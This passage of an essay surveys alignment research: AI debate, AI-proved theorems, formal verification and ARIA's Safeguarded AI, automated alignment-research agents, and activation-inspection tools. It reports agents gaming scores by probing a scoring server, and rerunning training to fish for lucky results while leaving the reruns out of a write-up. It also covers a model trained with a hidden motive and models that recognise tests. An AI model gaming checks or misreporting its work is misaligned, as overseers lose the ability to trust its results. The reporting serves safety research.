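This is real progress in theory because it replaces an impossible demand on the debaters with a weaker one. But Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the field still has no good solution to obfuscated arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate problem. Even if the judge is guaranteed to reach the right verdict, debaters could argue honestly and follow the rules while pursuing a hidden aim, and could disclose information through the transcript that they should have kept private.

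### What AI has proved in alignment theory

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced that a theorem about debate had been written out in Lean, and called the work "a fun exercise". AI can now do such work and also find new proofs. Few examples have been published in alignment theory, but two from 2026 show what AI has achieved there so far.

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents to learn when different minds will form the same concepts. A natural latent summarizes what two sets of observations have in common and can be worked out from either set alone. The temperature of a gas is an example, because a thermometer at either end of the container will show it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent involving some randomness exists, one computed directly from the data exists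 too, with errors at most nine times as large. Two other researchers found a mistake that invalidated the proof.

Lorell then spent about a month working with AI models and recovered the lost result in a Lean proof, with 1,771 in place of nine. Other people, also using AI, lowered the number to below seven and showed that it must be above two. Claude also found a counterexample to a stronger version of the theorem that one of them had hoped to prove. But Lorell considered the original AI proof unfit for human readers, and one of the people who lowered the number did not think the theorem was especially important to the wider research program.

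The other example answers a question from Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents for alignment. She wants fast methods of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, with a proven limit on their mistakes. One of her methods has such a limit for sequences that can be described briefly by copying earlier symbols at regular intervals. She wanted to know how much worse the limit gets for sequences that can instead be described briefly by interleaving shorter ones, as "ace" and "bdf" make "abcdef". She had proved that copying needs at most about n^(1/3) times as many instructions as interleaving, where n is the length of the sequence, and asked whether anyone could improve that bound.

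*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) shows that the right exponent is 1/4. For a million symbols, this lowers the factor from about 100 to about 32, ignoring constants. The result improves the guarantee for Kosoy's method, but the paper also proves that the gap is too large for the method to inherit the much stronger guarantee she wanted, so she will need a different approach. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean version, while Mayer chose the questions, selected the results and checked the main definitions.

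In both cases, people knew what they wanted to ask before AI answered it. Neither theorem makes a prediction about a trained language model.

### Proving theorems or finding the right ones

Irving argues for theory because researchers cannot test a training method on a superintelligence before one exists, but they can model one mathematically and ask whether the method would work in that model. He also expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a proof gives an AI system a clear signal of success. He thinks AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them.

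The opposing view is that proving theorems was never the main obstacle. A theorem helps only if its assumptions hold for real models, and a proof checker cannot confirm that. Resolution concedes much of this. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove. It expects its proofs to concern "toy" theories and does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves, so experiments will always be able to add to the confidence those proofs give.

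Success in number theory is a poor guide to whether AI can advance alignment theory, because mathematicians settled the relevant definitions long ago. Before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker result about the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement took nine lines and used a definition already in Lean's mathematical library, which left little room for cheating. There is no equally well-established definition of honesty or of deferring to people. An alignment theorist has to write one, and an AI could correctly prove many theorems from a bad definition.

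Finding true and useful statements is probably now the harder part, as critics argue, but cheap proofs help with that too. A theorist who can test a conjecture for a few hundred dollars can try many definitions and abandon those with absurd consequences. For example, Claude's counterexample to a conjecture about natural latents showed that only a weaker version could be true. The success rate might be low, since OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9 percent of the problems it received, though less famous problems may be easier. The larger limitation is that a definition can pass every mathematical test and still not describe anything inside a real model.

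### A test on a trained model

Theorists could make the dispute much easier to settle by publishing a set of problems, and what each solution would predict about a particular trained model, before giving the problems to AI. ARC's work is well suited to this. Researchers could run a small network billions of times to measure how often it fails on rare inputs, and keep the answer secret. If an AI-developed method then predicted the failure rate more accurately than sampling with the same computing power, it would have shown something about a real network that ordinary tests could not show without more computation.

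A test of debate could start with a proof that one protocol resists obfuscated arguments and another does not. Researchers would train models under each protocol, plant hidden flaws in the arguments, and see whether the judge made mistakes where the theory predicted. Resolution's founders hope to give AI companies similar results, using a proof and a small experiment to show which of two training methods works.

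If AI solved most of the problems but the predictions were wrong, then proofs were not the bottleneck. If the predictions were right and revealed a failure that developers' experiments had missed, companies would have a strong reason to spend more on theory. Organizers could also let AI systems write half of the problems, without telling the judges which half. If those problems led to equally good predictions, that would show AI can help choose problems as well as solve them.

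## Formal verification of software and of AI systems

Alignment theorists struggle to find definitions that describe real models. Software is easier to start verifying, because a program is already a precise mathematical object. But people who verify software still have to write a specification, which is easy to get wrong even for a very simple program.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Someone could correctly prove that the function meets its specification, even though it is useless. The programmer could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, but a function that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 might still pass. The specification has to require that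 every number appear in the output exactly as often as in the input, which leaves only one acceptable output for each input.

A proof that a sorting function meets that specification covers every possible list, whereas tests cover only the lists somebody tried. The proof doesn't cover speed, so a function too slow to be useful could still pass. It also assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. Every formal guarantee is limited in the same way, because it shows only that a program meets a particular specification if particular assumptions hold.

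### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

AI can produce large numbers of proofs that establish almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a previously published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a benchmark of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs stated no condition that the output had to meet, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop. Only 1.9 percent had a condition that referred to a separate specification.

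The 1.9 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because programmers can also write sensible conditions directly into the program, and the researchers' check does not count those. But referring to a specification does not guarantee a correct program either. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so the function can return 0 when given 5, 3 and 7. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which ties every proof to a specification, about 11 percent of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15 percent on another still failed hidden tests.

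### What seL4 cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with memory and hardware. Klein (2009) reports that it has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into research and tools that other projects could use.

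Before the main verification work began, people using and adapting the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Klein concedes that a proof like this shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But the specification was a third as long as the code and used simpler concepts, so people could check it more easily. The proof also ruled out whole classes of bugs, such as crashes and infinite loops.

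The original proof of seL4 left out 1,200 lines of start-up code in C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified it. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year.

Even so, seL4 has held up well. Attackers hired by DARPA, the US defense research agency, repeatedly tested systems containing verified components, including a helicopter that carried people, and the components withstood the attacks. Researchers have kept extending the proofs and, according to seL4's own site, recently proved that the kernel protects confidential data on 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser (2026) considers seL4's verification still unrivaled in breadth and depth, which also suggests that few projects have had the resources to match it.

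### AI makes proofs cheap

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes how much the cost of verifying small programs has fallen. The programmer wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in Lean. The decompressor uses a table of numbered states, and its fast inner loop works only if, for each symbol, exactly one of that symbol's states leads to each possible next state. The format's official description gives three sample tables to test against. Language models proved that the property holds for every table the table-building function can produce, and proved three other properties, in about 20 minutes and for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to prove. The finished decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one.

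Benchmarks show similar progress on small programs and more trouble with large ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether general models could write both code and proof for thousands of specifications, mostly of single functions. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, but on only 27 percent in Lean. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reports verifying 92.7 percent of the programs in an older Dafny benchmark.

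*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 whole software projects in Lean. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The proofs it missed often depended on facts about the whole program that the agent would have had to discover and prove first. Each attempt lasted at most 90 minutes, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a current agent would probably do better.

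Some agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This was legitimate, but a company that needed the speed would have had to include it in the specifications. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. AI can therefore help with specifications too, for example by proving that two requirements contradict each other, but it cannot prove that the requirements are the ones people want.

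Companies have begun to verify software they depend on. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof checker, describes a verified random-noise generator that Amazon uses to protect personal data, and work to verify SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used two specialized AI provers on cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation.

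The most instructive example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated the library into Lean and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that merely copied its input would also satisfy this theorem, so users also rely on the ordinary tests, which the Lean version passed, to know that it compresses files.

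Attackers can also look for flaws in the parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes testing the verified library with unusual inputs and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million runs found two bugs, both outside the verified code. This is good evidence for the proof, but the memory error could still have endangered a user.

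Verification works for ordinary code, and AI is removing its main obstacle, the labor of writing proofs. But AI is also making unverified code cheaper to produce. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) cites a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody had proved correct.

### Specialized provers and general models

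Some of this work may not need a general model. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a company's own computers, on existing seL4 proofs. The model proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems held out of its training. The best earlier result was 27 percent, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines specially trained models with traditional proof tools and proves up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark.

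These results suggest that a small specialized model can do a large share of routine proof work. They don't show that it could match current general models, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Zhang and colleagues also started with a model that could already write code, so their model is narrow in its use and final training but not in its earlier training.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these guarantees from software to what AI systems do in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They envision DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making general AI illegal unless its developer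 can give a quantitative limit on the danger, much as the law treats new drugs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least a limit on the probability of harm.

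For example, an AI might control the chlorine in a town's drinking water. The world model would describe how chlorine spreads and decays in the pipes, with ranges for uncertain quantities such as demand. The specification would require the concentration at every tap to stay between two limits. Before the AI changed a pump setting, the verifier would have to prove that the concentration would stay within those limits for every level of demand in the range. The plant would carry out only actions with a valid proof, so the AI's use would be bounded by this requirement rather than by containment. The AI itself could therefore be a general model that nobody understands.

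The barrier is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where assumptions remain implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in all possible worlds and needs no model. They also allow for error in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37 percent after a million steps, which a controller acting once a second would take in under twelve days.

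They give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to take power only if the world were predictable enough for such plans to work, in which case people could build good models too. The first reply is sound, but the second is weaker because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while the verifier's model has to cover every route to harm.

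### ARIA changes direction

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the program and was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked the AI's actions against a world model. Success was supposed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

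ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop specialized AI for the purpose, but canceled the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

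ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the program had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved false. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

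This history counts against relying on narrow models. An agency with money and good reasons to develop a specialist model decided that general models would make it unnecessary. But the agency was deciding how best to spend its budget while companies keep improving general models, and under a ban like Aguirre's the same £18 million might have been well spent. The program also adopted a more modest goal, moving from controlling what a powerful AI does to protecting the systems it might attack.

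Results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is also funding teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced who had won the first of these awards. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

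### Neural networks

A programmer can explain what each part of a sorting function is for, and a prover can use those explanations, but a neural network comes with none. One common type of artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, patterns of activity. Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, but verification still gets harder quickly as networks grow, and large language models are far larger than this example.

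Engineers can instead prove something about the network's effects without analyzing all its internal workings. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction must come to rest at the bottom because it keeps losing energy. Mathematicians can prove that a power grid will settle in a similar way if they find a quantity that falls at every step until the grid is stable. Under Ammann's program, AI would search for such quantities, called Lyapunov functions, and a small trusted checker would confirm them. Checking one takes much less work than finding it. Engineers can also pair a neural network with a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches to the backup in time. They then have to prove only that the combination is safe.

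Tegmark hopes to replace the network altogether. In his talk he describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a small network has learned and writes it as Python code. His team then translated the code into Dafny and proved that it added numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. He calls this a toy example, and a model that can hold a conversation is far more complex.

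Even a perfect prover could not guarantee that a chatbot is safe, because nobody has an adequate specification of safe behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Formalizing this rule would require a very detailed world model, since the same advice may help one person and hurt another. A rule against advice that the model believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Verification of neural networks is therefore more promising for controllers with a few measurable goals than for the general models that worry people most.

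### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

The sharpest criticism comes from Dickson (2024), who argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that no engineered system in physical use comes with a proof of good behavior. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof showed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

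Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain had taken Google years. He doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles before it becomes superintelligent, which would be too late. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, so someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

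In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but says that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with proof in mind. His main concern is to protect infrastructure, including the chips that AI runs on, rather than to prove that a general AI will behave well. He also points out that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. Another supporter of verification objects that Dickson makes the DNA example needlessly hard, because the proposal was for a synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies.

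This narrower goal is much more realistic, but it leaves out pathogens that nobody has thought to list. Software has the same problem. One commenter notes that a programmer can prove a program meets its specification, but can hardly prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much either, since engineers usually rely on measurements and approximations that hold only under certain conditions.

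Better learned models could help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyze, and correct those models as they gain experience. But Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions.

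Dickson is right about guarantees that an AI will do no harm of any kind, but his argument is weaker against modest guarantees about equipment that people design, measure and inspect. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and they were right. Dickson had also expected progress in proving theorems, but he doubted that AI would soon produce good enough models of the world, and easier proofs do not resolve that doubt. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly concludes that verified software built by AI is worth having, but that it is no substitute for work on AI safety and would not be competitive as a replacement for general AI.

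### A guarantee that attackers can test

A trial at a real plant could settle much of the dispute. For example, the operators of a waterworks could let a general AI control part of the plant through a verifier, with safety engineers and an independent shutdown system standing by. They would publish the world model, the specification and every assumption in advance. An independent team would then spend a year trying to push the water outside its limits by attacking the software, feeding the sensors false readings, and creating unusual but possible conditions. A similar plant with conventional controls would face the same attacks.

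Investigators would trace each failure to the code, the specification, the world model or the hardware. If the verified plant failed about as often as the conventional one, mostly because the world model was wrong, Dickson's case would be much stronger. If it stayed within its limits under attacks that defeated the conventional plant, supporters could reasonably ask regulators to require such guarantees elsewhere. One year without a failure would prove little about a promised rate of one failure in a thousand years, so the attackers would have to focus on conditions where the world model was most likely to be wrong.

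ARIA's current contests will test verified software against independent attackers, which should show how far seL4's success extends to code that AI helped write. They will not test guarantees about physical systems, though the canceled second phase might have. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve, but the program has only about a year left.

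## Which parts of alignment research tools can do

Nobody can prove that a chatbot is honest, so alignment researchers mostly run experiments in which they change how they train a model and measure whether it behaves better. AI agents can now run many of these experiments without help, and two studies from Anthropic in 2026 show how much the agents can achieve when success is measured by a number.

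### A research problem with a score

The first study, from April, concerns training a strong model with a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for an AI system more capable than they are. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the task despite the mistakes, but at worst it copies them and ends up no better than the weak model.

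Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels. If the student reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.75.

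The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own isolated workspace and started with a vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents thought of methods, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. A separate server returned the PGR of each attempt. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

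One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model's first guess matches the label. It then corrects the doubtful labels and trains the student on the result.

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents, which worked many more hours and could submit unlimited attempts, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the test data. The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks, judging math solutions and judging code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the top method's PGR was 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where it was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at judging code.

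The gains did not carry over to a production model. When the researchers applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Sonnet's first guesses about the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one method and one simple way of reading the guesses, so the result is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer. But it is a good reason to distrust a high score on small models until someone repeats it on a large one.

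The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but they had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a test score, so being able to check results gives less assurance here than it does in mathematics.

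### Training away ten kinds of misbehavior

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is closer to what developers do before they release a model. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that made a small open model behave better. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one AI chip.

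Chen and colleagues took several precautions against gaming. The score multiplied the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one unimproved scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not invent a justification afterward.

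The best methods were then tested on a benchmark that the agents did not know about, and in automated audits with Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to try to make the target misbehave. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the audit results matched the benchmark results in almost every case. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize.

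All ten methods also made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The test for lost abilities did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only somewhat larger ones. The monitors found less cheating than in April. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 safety researchers. Each researcher had published on the failure in question and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better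 when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, although all of them had read the same published research.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it assembled roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is much more encouraging than the April attempt with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same audit score, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result overstates how much of Anthropic's own work the 2,400 examples could replace.

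### Whether a narrow model could have done it

In both studies, a general model worked inside a sandbox to raise a numerical score. The results are therefore evidence for the bounded use of general models, and nobody has tried a narrow model on the same task.

Some details suggest that a specialist system could do much of this work. The agents' methods were not very original. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them followed one earlier paper's approach, and on power seeking, 95 percent came from one family of training methods. Cutting off the agents' internet access made no detectable difference, though Chen and colleagues tried this only once. A model trained on machine learning papers, code and experiment logs might find many of the same methods.

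A research tool would still need to understand what it was doing. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues compared agents with evolutionary search, a simpler technique that keeps the highest-scoring attempts and varies them. The search might abandon a good idea because one setting was wrong, while an agent could read the training log, fix the setting and try again. The agents in the August study also had to build training data about flattery, privacy and deception, which takes some knowledge of how people behave.

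Alignment research draws on programming, AI research and human psychology, all of which MIRI lists as dangerous subjects. An AI specialized in alignment research would probably be narrower than Claude, but its developers would still have to contain it.

### Harder research questions

Anthropic acknowledges that the April problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success. The research group Epoch AI set a problem that also had a score but was harder to make progress on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

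Adjusted for slower training, Sol's gain was 15 percent of the human method's, and Sol seems to have achieved it by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical training until random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its log that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better but still fell short of the human paper's result, even though it had probably seen that paper in training.

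A clear score is therefore not enough. The agents in April probably did so much better because they started from a weak baseline and could try each idea in under two hours. Epoch's agents had to improve on a method that was already strong.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had no score to work toward. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional money for experiments. One question, which is close to alignment research, concerns the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how developers can control them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

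The agents did all the engineering themselves, including fixing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses even resembled those of the original authors. But they lacked judgment about which results to trust and when to start over. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in much the same ways when it attempted one of the questions.

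Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about concluding that AI is already better at criticizing research than at doing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Two papers are also a tiny sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that their own well-known position on self-improving AI could have influenced their work. Newer models may do better, but they still have trouble with ordinary professional tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

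### Tools for looking inside a model

Of the tools used in alignment research, inspection tools come closest to being narrow systems. They describe a model, and people decide how to respond. Most read activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it is built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labeler | Texts that strongly activate one feature | A short label | A general language model |
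| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | A language model with extra training |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | Two copies of the model under study |
| Auditing agent | A kind of misbehavior to look for | Test conversations and a score | General models in bounded use |

A feature labeler can be accurate and still miss something important because it works from a fixed set of features that another program has already extracted from the activations. That set may have gaps, and checking a label's predictions on new texts does not reveal them.

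An activation oracle can answer any question in words, so it doesn't need a fixed set of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play a game in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. From the model's activations, the oracle identified both the goal of the game and the word, "tree". This is a good test because the researchers knew the answer and the word never appeared in the conversation.

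Many other tests are less convincing because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if a user mentions being a nurse and the oracle reports that the model thinks the user is a nurse, anyone could have learned the same thing from the transcript.

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, from May 2026, avoids this limitation. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, uses only that text to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both models for a close match, which favors text that includes what matters most for rebuilding the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni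 et al., 2026) reports match scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

A close match does not prove that the text is true, since the two models could in principle use words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether changing the text would change what the model did. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and Claude then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

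A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with the new tool identified the motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the data that had instilled it. This was still a large improvement over other inspection tools, with which the agent succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

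The tool's output suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Developers need to know this because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. But the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes include made-up details. People can check claims about the conversation against the transcript, but claims about the model's thinking are much harder to check, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of words about each activation, which takes too much computation to monitor a model throughout its training.

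Auditing agents such as Petri investigate a model by talking to it, so they don't need access to its activations. Their scores are hard to validate because nobody knows how often the model would misbehave in real use. Chen and colleagues found that audit scores improved as benchmark scores did, which is reassuring, but both could miss the same problem. Planted motives, like the one in Haiku, are a better test because the researchers know what the audit should find.

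These tools produce a narrow kind of output but rely on broad knowledge. To describe whatever a general model might be representing, a tool needs a vocabulary about as broad as the model's, which is presumably why the autoencoder works best when it starts as a copy of that model. The autoencoder is still much safer than an agent because it only writes descriptions. But a strict limit on model size would apply to the tool as well as to the model it inspects.

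### Errors that reviewers miss

Even with good training methods and inspection tools, somebody has to decide whether the next model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for this decision an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. They argue that having each generation of AI help assess its successor could go disastrously wrong, even if none of the AIs doing this research is trying to sabotage it.

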